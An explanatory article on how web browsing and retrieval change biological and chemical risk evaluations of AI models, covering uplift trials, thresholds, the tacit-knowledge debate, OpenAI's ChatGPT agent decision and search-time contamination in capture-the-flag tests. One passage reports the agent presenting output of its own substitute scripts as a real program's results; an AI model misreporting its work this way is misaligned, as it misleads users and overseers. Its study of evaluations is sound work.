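# Web browsing and retrieval in biological and chemical capability assessments

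## What browsing and retrieval are, and three comparisons that test them

AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers test whether large language models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In some tests, the model answers questions by itself. In others, researchers recruit people, give some of them a model, and compare their performance with that of the people without one. The results inform release decisions because the largest developers have published safety frameworks that tie stronger safeguards or a delayed release to evidence of dangerous capability.

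Many commercial models can now search the web while they answer, which complicates tests of their biological and chemical capabilities because part of what they write comes from pages that anyone with a search engine could have opened. Some people conclude that search therefore adds no danger. Others think it makes a model considerably more useful to a would-be attacker, and still others think that a test score obtained with search is a poor measure of the model's own ability. These groups often rely on different kinds of measurement, so we need to distinguish the measurements before we can assess the arguments.

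### How outside text reaches a model

A model answers closed-book when it relies only on its training, and open-book when it can also consult documents. Retrieval means giving the model text from any outside source when it answers. Browsing is the kind of retrieval in which the model itself searches the live web.

Browsing is a loop. The user asks a question, the model writes a search query, and a search engine returns a list of titles, snippets and addresses. The model opens some of the pages, which adds their text to its context. It may then write another query using what it has just read, such as a technical term from one page or a paper that another page cited. The loop can run once or many times before the model answers, usually with links. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a model trained to browse this way. It learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files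 by practising on graded browsing tasks, and it adjusts its approach according to what it finds.

With retrieval over a fixed collection, by contrast, someone chooses the documents beforehand, perhaps a dozen papers or a database of laboratory protocols. Software typically cuts them into passages and builds an index. When a question comes in, the software finds the passages that match it best and pastes them into the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the crudest version, the tester pastes in the paper without any lookup. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It includes a made-up example report in which the model uses RAG to access PubMed (an index of biomedical papers) and two scientific databases.

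The distinction matters for testing because testers control what a fixed collection contains and can make sure the test answers are not in it. They cannot do this for the whole web, where a model may find answers or hints during the test and get a score that overstates its ability, a problem known as search-time contamination. A second team can also rerun a test a year later with the same fixed collection, whereas the web will have changed. In simple retrieval, the software does one lookup and stops, while a browsing model decides what to look for next. This difference is one of degree, because a model can also query a database repeatedly. Still, a finding about a model given ten papers does not automatically hold for the same model with a browser.

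### Benchmarks, trials and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them, which the model takes alone. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat. Testers ought to decide in advance which cut-offs matter for safety, and often only a score on one side of a cut-off supports a firm conclusion. In another of their specimen reports, McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices, meaning undergraduates in science and engineering subjects, score 60%. A model that scores below 60% has failed an easy test, which is strong evidence that it lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or above is only some evidence that the model has the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is likely much easier than helping with real bench work. Search can matter a lot near such a cut-off. If a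 model scores 55% without search and 65% with it, the testers can rule out expert-level skill only for the model without search.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines human uplift trials as studies that measure how AI access affects human performance, using randomised controlled trials or similar methods. In trials that concern weapons, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment arm, which can use both an AI model and the web, or to an internet-only control arm, which can use the web but no AI model. Both arms attempt the same task. Because assignment is random, the researchers can attribute a difference between the arms to the model, provided the control group did not use one.

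That gap is the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word. The research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it in relation to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. In the deep research card, OpenAI also uses it for the extra points a model gained on hacking exercises when it could browse, with no human participant involved. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says the notion "is not well defined and therefore difficult to operationalize as a measurement." Here, uplift means how much better people do with a model than with the comparison resources, usually the internet alone.

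A capability threshold is a level of capability that a developer defines in its safety framework, generally in words. Under the framework OpenAI was using in February 2025, a model would reach the "High" level for biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and an internal Safety Advisory Group used test results to judge whether it had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, quote similar phrases from several companies, such as OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and Anthropic's "significantly help". The most important word in OpenAI's phrase is "counterfactual", because it limits the question to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing resources already allow.

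Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, try to turn such phrases into numbers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They define "material uplift" as the increase in an adversary's capability over what he could achieve with other public tools, such as standard internet search, open literature and community forums. In their trial design, a gain must be statistically significant and amount to at least 10% of the scale's range. It must also hold both for people who plan with the model from the start and for people who use it to revise an existing plan. Because the baseline includes internet search, a model that only ran the searches its user would have run anyway, no faster or better, would give no uplift on this definition.

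### Three comparisons

Three quantities get mixed up in discussions of search:

1. The search effect on the model is the model's score with search minus its score without.
2. Uplift is the score of people with the internet and a model, minus the score of people with the internet alone.
3. The search effect for the user is the score of people with the internet and a browsing model, minus the score of people with the internet and a non-browsing model.

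An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a model and several groups of people take the same test, marked out of 100.

| Who takes the test (invented figures) | Score |
|---|---|
| Model alone, without search | 40 |
| Model alone, with search | 52 |
| People with the internet only | 10 |
| People with the internet and a non-browsing model | 30 |
| People with the internet and a browsing model | 33 |

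The search effect on the model is 52 − 40 = 12 points. Uplift is 30 − 10 = 20 points with the non-browsing model and 33 − 10 = 23 points with the browsing one. The search effect for the user is 33 − 30 = 3 points.

On these figures, the model became 3 points more dangerous when its developer switched search on. That would fall short of the 10-point minimum that Gupta and colleagues would apply to a 100-point scale, while both uplift figures would clear it. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these figures as what the test found. It could write "Web search raises model's score by 30 per cent" (12 is 30% of 40) or "People with a browsing model do more than three times as well as people with the internet", but neither headline gives the increase in danger from adding search.

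The search effect for the user is also the difference between the two uplifts, 23 − 20. The uplifts can come from separate published trials, one with browsing and one without, only if both trials used the same model, task, type of participants and rules for the control arm. Separate trials seldom match on all four. The clean way to measure the effect is to randomise people among three arms in one trial: internet only, internet with the non-browsing model, and internet with the same model allowed to browse.

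Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a different set of three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. This design measures uplift and also shows whether people with the model do as well as the model alone. In the invented example they do not, since people with the non-browsing model score 30 and the model alone scores 40. But the design does not isolate the effect of search unless researchers also vary the model's access to it. Vaccaro and colleagues list tool use and retrieval among the factors that studies should specify in advance and, where possible, manipulate.

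### Why a gain for the model may not reach the user

Switching off search in a benchmark removes it altogether, but a person using a model with search switched off still has a browser. They can run a query, open a page, copy the text into the chat and ask what it means, so the non-browsing model is also working from retrieved text. The browsing model adds only convenience and any advantage it has over this particular person in choosing what to look for. For a competent and patient searcher, that may be very little.

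If participants ask vague questions or disbelieve correct answers, they also won't get the full benefit of a 12-point gain in the model's score. Contamination can also open a gap between benchmark scores and practical help. A model that finds a benchmark's answer key online will score higher, but this doesn't help someone attempting a practical task with no answer key.

The reverse could happen too. A model might score 80 on a benchmark closed-book and 82 with search, a search effect on the model of only 2 points, because the questions cover textbook material it learned in training. The same model's searches might help novices much more on a long task that depends on scattered or recent information, if they don't know the technical terms to search for, can't tell a sound source from a bad one, and run out of time. By running fifty searches for them, the model might raise their score from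 35 to 50 (these figures are also invented), a search effect for the user of 15 points. Being able to paste pages in doesn't help novices much if they can't find the right page. So I expect the search effect for the user to be largest among unskilled people on long tasks, who are roughly the people the novice thresholds are about.

### Risk ratios and odds ratios

The examples above use a difference, but trials often report a ratio. Suppose 10% of the control arm and 30% of the treatment arm complete a task. The difference is 20 percentage points. The risk ratio is the treatment rate divided by the control rate, 30 ÷ 10 = 3.0, so people with the model were three times as likely to succeed. ("Risk" comes from medicine and here means the probability of the outcome.) When scores are success rates, the risk ratio is the same as the uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose as their main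 measure.

The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11, in the control arm and 30 to 70, or about 0.43, in the treatment arm, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.9. The risk ratio for the same trial is 3.0, so a reader who takes the odds ratio to mean "3.9 times as likely" overstates the result. The error is negligible when outcomes are rare but grows as they become more common. The odds ratio is about 3.1 for 1% against 3% and 21 for 30% against 90%, although the risk ratio is 3.0 in both cases. Researchers use odds ratios anyway because logistic regression, a standard method for adjusting for differences such as participants' education, produces them directly.

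Both kinds of ratio also omit the baseline success rate. A rise from 1% to 5% and one from 10% to 50% both give a risk ratio of 5, though the second adds ten times as many successes. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the risk ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a flag for a new capability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the effect in its original units alongside a standardised measure such as an odds ratio, with a confidence interval, which avoids most of these misreadings.

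### What researchers usually measure

The search effect on the model is the easiest of the three quantities to measure, since testers can run a benchmark twice, changing only one setting. OpenAI tested its deep research model with and without browsing, and McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report results with different levels of tool access, or to state that they did no such testing. Measuring uplift takes far more resources, but a body of trials now exists. In mid-2025, Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people running them. Fifteen were randomised trials with at least two arms, one with access to a language model and one control. Six of the 16 dealt mainly with biology or biological risk.

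Measuring the search effect for the user requires another arm and, if the effect is small, many more people. A trial needs about 60 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 3,800 in each arm to detect a difference between 30% and 33%. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' sample had 110 participants in total. A trial of that size could miss a small search effect, so a null result would not show that the effect was zero.

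The forum post *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing two AI-assisted groups in software work, one using the current generation of AI and the other using the next. It proposes this partly because programmers are now so used to AI that a group without it is hard to assemble. A trial could compare people using browsing models with people using non-browsing models in the same way. The dispute over search is mostly about this comparison, which measures the search effect for the user, while published work mostly measures uplift and the search effect on the model.

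## The view that search only returns what is already public

People who see little danger in search expect it to make almost no difference to the user, because a browsing model only opens pages that were already online. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US government body, made the same argument about language models in general in January 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) quotes its conclusion that models did not significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon, because they provided no information beyond what was on the internet.

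The full argument has three premises:

1. The information is public.
2. A would-be misuser can find it.
3. Finding it is not what stops him.

The view that search only returns what is already public can rest on two arguments, which a critic has to answer separately. One is that if misusers can easily find the pages themselves, a model that does so only saves them time. The other is that misusers who lack the skill, the materials or a laboratory will fail, even though the model may well find pages they would have missed.

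### The comparison with a search engine

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) worked out the marginal-risk argument in detail. They examined whether developers should publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone run or modify it. They proposed assessing the marginal risk of publication, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by closed models or older technologies such as web search. On their account, a model that gives out biological information available on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk.

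"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for assessing misuse risk: identify the threat, describe the risk without open models, describe existing defences, show the marginal risk, assess how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. It grades one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse. The biosecurity study identified its threat clearly and partly covered existing defences, but it did not address the other four steps. It did not compare the model's output with what was already on the internet. Showing that a model can accurately describe a dangerous pathogen is therefore weak evidence of marginal risk unless someone also checks what a search engine returns.

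Kapoor and colleagues thought the research was insufficient to tell how large the marginal risk was for bioweapons, so they did not conclude that it was low. They judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software flaws and considerable for faked intimate images.

The argument that a model only returns what is already public was made about closed-book models, but it suits browsing models even better. A browsing model usually links to its sources, so anyone can check that those pages are public, whereas the source of a closed-book answer is hard to trace.

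In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies of whether language models help people gather information and plan a biological attack, and found the evidence thin. One study, of students with no scientific training, did not compare the models with the internet. Trials by RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving the sample size or saying whether the result was statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues write that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but they also list the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, had worked on three of the four studies.

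They concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet alone. They also knew of no empirical study connecting better access to information with success at the later stages of an attack, and they warned that dismissing the risk from AI would be irresponsible. That seems a fair reading of the evidence at the time, though the trials were small and the newest model in the four studies was Claude 3.

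### What OpenAI noticed about the web

Some of the best evidence that the material is easy to find comes from a developer, OpenAI. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 100 people researched the stages of creating a biological threat, half with the internet alone and half with GPT-4 as well. OpenAI staff examined the participants' search histories and concluded that online resources held more dangerous content than they had realised, and that protocols and troubleshooting advice, even for quite dangerous pathogens, were easier to find than they had expected.

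Yet bioterrorism has been rare, so OpenAI inferred that other factors, such as access to a laboratory or expertise in microbiology and virology, were more likely to be the bottleneck. It added that easier access to physical technology could change this, for example through the spread of cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers.

Attacks would also be rare if few people wanted to carry one out, which weakens the inference from rarity. The historical record alone doesn't show how much is due to missing skill and how much to missing motive. OpenAI also did not claim that search adds nothing. The GPT-4 models in its trial could not browse, and it listed this as a limitation because tools such as browsing could "non-trivially improve" their usefulness.

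### Tacit knowledge

The fullest case that information is not the obstacle draws on the history of weapons programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or formulas, from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or watching. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at one institute designed it and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make it work until a team of designers joined them. Adapting the process to the plant took another three years of experiments, and it took five years to achieve production.

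She thinks analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly when they treat it as a set of tips that a good enough chatbot could pass on. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team splits up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A novice who asks a model for help also can't tell when the answer is wrong, and even a correct answer doesn't give him laboratory skills. George Mason University (2024), introducing a podcast with her, adds that new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

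Stepnogorsk is strong evidence that documents aren't enough, since the people who failed with them worked at a weapons plant and had samples as well as instructions. It is weaker evidence about a lone attacker, who has far less expertise but may also be attempting something much smaller than military production.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, set out this objection carefully, which sometimes makes them useful to sceptics, but they don't fully accept it. They agree that text-based tests miss somatic tacit knowledge, which people acquire through physical practice, and barely address the problem of getting access to a well-equipped laboratory. Still, they suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of somatic knowledge, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it well above the other obstacles and much tacit knowledge isn't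 physical.

### Who defends the view now

AI companies still make the simple version of the argument. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises an April New York Times report in which biosecurity experts described alarming answers from commercial chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks.

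Independent defenders of this view put more emphasis on skill. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, accepts that language models have made instructions faster and easier to find, but argues that "finding instructions isn't the hard part." Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, stresses the gap between theory and practice in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In September 2026, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy said current chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which was relaying another New York Times article. He thought models built specifically for biological research might change this.

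Arnold and Mauroni's *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026) supports this view only loosely. Arnold and Mauroni, who specialise in weapons policy, object that hypothetical AI-enabled attacks are drawing attention away from weapons that states already have. Their objection is about priorities, and it would stand even if search made models more useful to someone trying to misuse them.

### Who can find it

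Whatever a browsing model retrieves is almost by definition public, except for material behind paywalls or in private databases. But a novice might not have been able to find it, because they may not know the right search terms.

OpenAI's participants are a poor guide to how well a novice would do. Half had biology PhDs and laboratory experience. The rest had taken at least one university biology course, and OpenAI acknowledged that they were more educated and experienced than it had intended. Finding the documents was also easier than using them. On four of the five tasks, very few participants scored 9 or 10 out of 10 for accuracy.

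Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument further weakens this premise. If a novice can't tell good AI guidance from bad, he can't tell a good web page from a bad one either. Sceptics who rely on her work to argue that a misuser will fail therefore can't easily claim that he would have found everything he needed by himself.

The claim that the information is all public is also questionable. Ho and Berg cite the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. The test's developers meant the answers to be impossible to find online, so the low score suggests that a good deal of practical knowledge can't be found with a quick search. It doesn't show that experts search badly. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% without human help, so some of what they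 can tell a user is probably not on any page the user could have opened. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist quoted by SFist, was worried that a chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it," which a search engine is much less likely to do.

### What stops him

The last premise is the strongest, and simple arithmetic shows how much it supports. Suppose a misuser succeeds only if he gets the right information and then manages everything else, from obtaining materials to the laboratory work. His chance of success is the probability that he gets the information multiplied by the probability that he manages the rest once he has it. The figures below are invented and assume that the model supplies only information.

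| Case | Gets the information, without and with the model | Manages the rest | Succeeds, without and with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| He could find it himself | 95%, 100% | 30% | 28.5%, 30% |
| Skill stops him | 20%, 80% | 0.1% | 0.02%, 0.08% |
| Neither is true | 20%, 80% | 30% | 6%, 24% |

When his main obstacle is a lack of skill, the model quadruples his chance of success, but only from 2 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000. Even a perfect library or a virologist who answered all his questions would raise it only to 10 in 10,000. Whether the added 6 in 10,000 is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do, and it might not be tolerable for a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

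The Soviet designers who travelled to Stepnogorsk supplied information and also worked beside the staff, which improved the staff's chance of managing the rest of the work. A model that only fetches pages can't give this second kind of help, but one that helps a user work out why an experiment failed might give a little of it. In that case, the calculation above understates the model's effect.

Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument mostly dispute how unlikely people are to manage the steps that depend on tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also cite past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses, and argue that language models can put much of what such projects need into words. The Norwegian's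 case is better evidence about chemistry than about biology. As Olvera notes, a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, whereas a single stray bacterium can multiply and ruin a culture. But because the tacit-knowledge argument is mostly about living organisms, it may offer much less reassurance about chemical weapons.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written by Jia, Bostock and Mak for SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, answers this view by ranking laboratory skills in biology according to how long a beginner takes to learn them. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision and weeks without. Learning to follow a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but say that the simplest route to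 misuse doesn't require it.

Some of this disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to pipette a liquid properly, which is probably a few days' practice and fits the SecureBio estimates quite well. The two sides still disagree about whether an attacker could get by with skills that take weeks to learn or would need those that take years. A laboratory trial that found no significant uplift for novices partly supports the sceptics. Several of them nonetheless expect the barrier to weaken. Olvera thinks that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer, and the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* raises a similar possibility as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

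Even if the sceptics are right about skill, their argument applies equally to a model answering without search, so it gives no reason to treat search as safer than the rest of the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. The companies therefore can't dismiss the risk from search on the grounds that such people lack skill. They would have to show that those people could have found the same pages without the model.

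## The view that search makes a model more useful to a misuser

People who worry about search mostly accept that the pages are public, but they doubt that a novice could do much with them unaided. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the internet as "cluttered with contradictory and misleading information". A website also can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure, whereas a good enough model could point them to reliable sources and interpret their results as they came in. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares this to technical support for someone who doesn't understand computers, except that the help would continue for weeks or months.

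Both arguments would apply to a model without search. The case against search in particular also depends on the claim that a model gives this help noticeably better when it can look things up.

### From a public page to a usable answer

Suppose a student is separating the pigments in a spinach leaf by thin-layer chromatography, in which a solvent creeps up a coated plate and carries each pigment a different distance. Her pigments smear into one long streak. The remedy is public, but she misses it because she searches for "green smear" and the useful pages use the term "tailing". When she finds some of those pages, one attributes the problem to the solvent and another to too much extract on the plate, and she can't tell which is right. The best page also calls for a solvent that her school doesn't stock.

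So a novice may fail to find information that is public, or may find it without recognising that it is correct or knowing how to apply it to their own situation. The calculation in the previous section treated getting the right information as a single event. The table below splits it into four steps, with invented figures. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Internet only | Internet and non-browsing model | Internet and browsing model |
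|---|---|---|---|
| A public page has the answer | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The user finds it | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| He recognises it as correct | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| He fits it to his situation | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| All four | 9% | 32% | 45% |

The browsing model leads the non-browsing one by at most 10 points at any single step, but it finishes 13 points ahead because the small advantages multiply across steps. The model without search still accounts for most of the improvement over the internet alone, 23 of the 36 points.

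### What a browsing model could add

Any competent model can turn "green smear" into "tailing", because it learned the vocabulary in training. A browsing model can also search for the term and revise its own queries, so the student never has to realise that the first query was wrong.

A model with search can also read far more than a misuser would. The solvent mixture she needs might appear only in a supplementary file to a paper about something else. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that browses the web and carries out tasks on websites. Two virologists from SecureBio tested it for about ten hours and found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts invited by OpenAI thought it could reduce days of research to minutes. These were expert impressions,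 and nobody timed a novice doing the same work.

Even if search only saves time, that could matter because, as Amodei concedes, many violent people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with a model guiding them. By cutting the reading required, search would remove some of the protection their impatience provides, though the laboratory work would take as long as before. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also takes cost into account. It tracks a type of harm only if the same kind of person could not already cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools.

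Sources often conflict. Two papers may report different positions for the same pigment because they used different solvents, and the student may assume that one is wrong. A model that opens both methods sections can detect the difference. It may also find a primary source that contradicts a widely copied error. Some evidence of this comes from harmless questions. ChatGPT agent scored slightly lower than o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on a test of general knowledge. OpenAI staff found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the answer key, including places where Wikipedia may have been wrong.

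Search also lets a model check its own memory. Without it, a model may confidently name the wrong pigment as the one that travels furthest. OpenAI designed its deep research model to rely heavily on search, partly to reduce such errors, and found it more accurate than earlier models on questions about people. Some of its answers were marked wrong only because the test was out of date, for instance about how many children a well-known person had. Similarly, a laboratory supplier might change the coating on its plates after a model's training ends, and only the current manual would mention it.

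The same tests showed how this help can fail. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a biological design program, the agent couldn't install it, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. The seven experts warned that the agent's incorrect details could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. A list of links might also make a novice trust a bad answer more. If so, the browsing model's figure in the table for recognising correct information should be lower, perhaps lower than the figure for the internet alone.

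### "The user can search too"

The obvious objection is that the user also has a browser. Defenders of this view answer that a novice does not know what to search for. This is a good answer when the alternative to the model is the internet alone. Anthropic's results support it, since people with Claude scored much higher on written planning tasks than people with only the internet.

The answer is much weaker when the alternative is the same model without search, since the student can learn the word "tailing" from that model and then do the search herself. Browsing still adds searches she wouldn't have thought of or bothered with, along with checks on the model's claims. The checks may matter most to a novice, since people tend to look up only what they already doubt.

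Another version of the objection is that collecting public facts adds nothing to them. OpenAI had already rejected this reasoning for personal data. Its deep research card warns that scattered facts about a person may reveal little separately but a great deal in combination, and OpenAI trains its models to withhold a private individual's home address even when it is online. The comparison with weapons is imperfect because a stalker who has the address has most of what he wanted, while someone with a complete set of laboratory papers still has to do the experiments.

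### How OpenAI acted on this view

OpenAI rated deep research Medium for chemical and biological risk in February 2025 because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several biology tests suggested that the company's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and OpenAI expected them to do so soon. OpenAI also said that web research added risk, since a model that reasons over what it finds might give more detailed guidance than the company's other models.

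In April, OpenAI revised its High level, which now measures a model's help to novices against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That baseline includes ordinary search engines but not ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This excludes complete beginners but may well include some of the people the seven experts thought ChatGPT agent would help most, who were graduate students and researchers from other disciplines with laboratory experience.

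OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) placed o3 below the High capability level and predicted that forthcoming models would reach it. OpenAI acknowledged that these judgements depended on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon.

ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July. It combined deep research with Operator, an earlier product that worked through a visual browser, and added a terminal for running code. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold, that the new one was somewhat better, and that a series of individually minor improvements could take a model past it. OpenAI used biological tests as the indicator for the whole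 category because it considered biological threats potentially more severe, so the decision is weak evidence about chemical weapons.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, rejected the idea that models only provide what search could find. "That may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today," he wrote on social media, as quoted in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025). He argued that materials are less of an obstacle in biology than in nuclear weapons, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. Without safeguards, he said, ChatGPT agent could narrow the knowledge gap and give advice closer to an expert's.

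Barak's concession about 2024 fits the review that Peppin and colleagues published that December. His "definitely" is compatible with OpenAI's lack of definitive evidence, because a model can tell people things they would not have found by searching and still fail to get a novice through a whole project. Barak also said he could not be sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm. The expert assessments support his claim about search, although OpenAI's quiz for non-biologists found no large advantage over search engines and other non-AI resources.

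OpenAI's safeguards covered browsing as well as the final answer. It trained the agent to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold actionable detail on research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Automated monitors checked users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its answers, and OpenAI blocked some websites. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, Teran praised the company for acting before it had proof. She still wanted to know how well the protections would withstand attempts to get round them, and how quickly OpenAI would notice a misuser.

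### Browsing or the underlying model

OpenAI did not attribute the July decision to browsing, and its framework did not require it to. The framework measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, so all of that help counts, whether it comes from training or from the web. A model could therefore reach High even if turning on search made no difference to its users.

Browser access can't have been the deciding factor by itself, because deep research had a browser in February and was rated Medium. OpenAI had also tested o3 with browsing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, and let it browse the web during training. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below High.

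By July, the model seems to have become better at using the web. SecureBio's testers found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that gained little from finding and analysing several sources, and better on tasks that gained a lot. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user. On ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, though SecureBio had chosen the questions because o3 usually got them wrong.

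An accident during the testing suggests the same thing. At one stage the agent apparently stopped carrying out long sequences of searching, reasoning and running code, and began to answer after one short step. The agent's scores dropped below o3's on the questions SecureBio was using at the time, which came from two of its other benchmarks. The loss of search may explain the drop, but so may the shorter reasoning.

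Better web research therefore probably contributed to the July decision, but OpenAI already considered the underlying models close to the High threshold, and they might soon have reached it anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* gives the same classification to gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model. That model could also search the web in ChatGPT, so its classification doesn't show how much of the risk came from search.

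## The view that scores with search switched on mislead

Comparing a model's scores with and without browsing can mislead if the browsing model finds the test's answers online, because the developer may mistake the rise in score for new capability. People who raise this objection think a benchmark score is a bad way to tell whether search is harmful, at least until someone has checked what the model read. They may still believe that it is harmful.

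### Leaks in training and leaks during the test

Test answers can also leak into training data, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers try to prevent this by removing test questions from the data. Even if they succeed, search-time contamination can happen because the model can open a page with the answers during the test. OpenAI therefore wanted to test its deep research model with problems whose solutions appear nowhere on the public internet. The date of the test also matters, because the same model can score higher in June than in January if someone posted the answers in March.

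Leaks through search are easier to investigate than leaks into training data, though. Testers can check the log of a run to see which pages the model opened, then block a page and ask the question again. Removing a page from a trained model is harder. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measures leaks into training data by pretraining models on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of a maths benchmark.

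Researchers disagree about what counts as a leak. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) counts a clue only if it derives from the test itself, such as an answer key or a forum post discussing one of the questions. A textbook chapter on the same chemistry would not count. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts finding the article a question was based on. This broader definition makes sense for a test of reasoning, but it is harder to defend for a test of what a product could do for a misuser, because the misuser's model could open the same article.

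### OpenAI's capture-the-flag analysis

The clearest example comes from the hacking exercises OpenAI used to test deep research in February 2025. In these exercises, known as capture-the-flag, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string, the flag. Players publish write-ups of past exercises, and some include the flag. OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each of more than 100 public exercises, which spanned three levels of difficulty.

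Its main measure was roughly the share of exercises that the model solved at least once in 12 attempts. It also calculated the single-attempt success rate, before and after removing runs in which the model found hints or solutions online.

| Level | 12 attempts, no browsing | 12 attempts, browsing | Single attempt, browsing, all runs | Single attempt, browsing, contaminated runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
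| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

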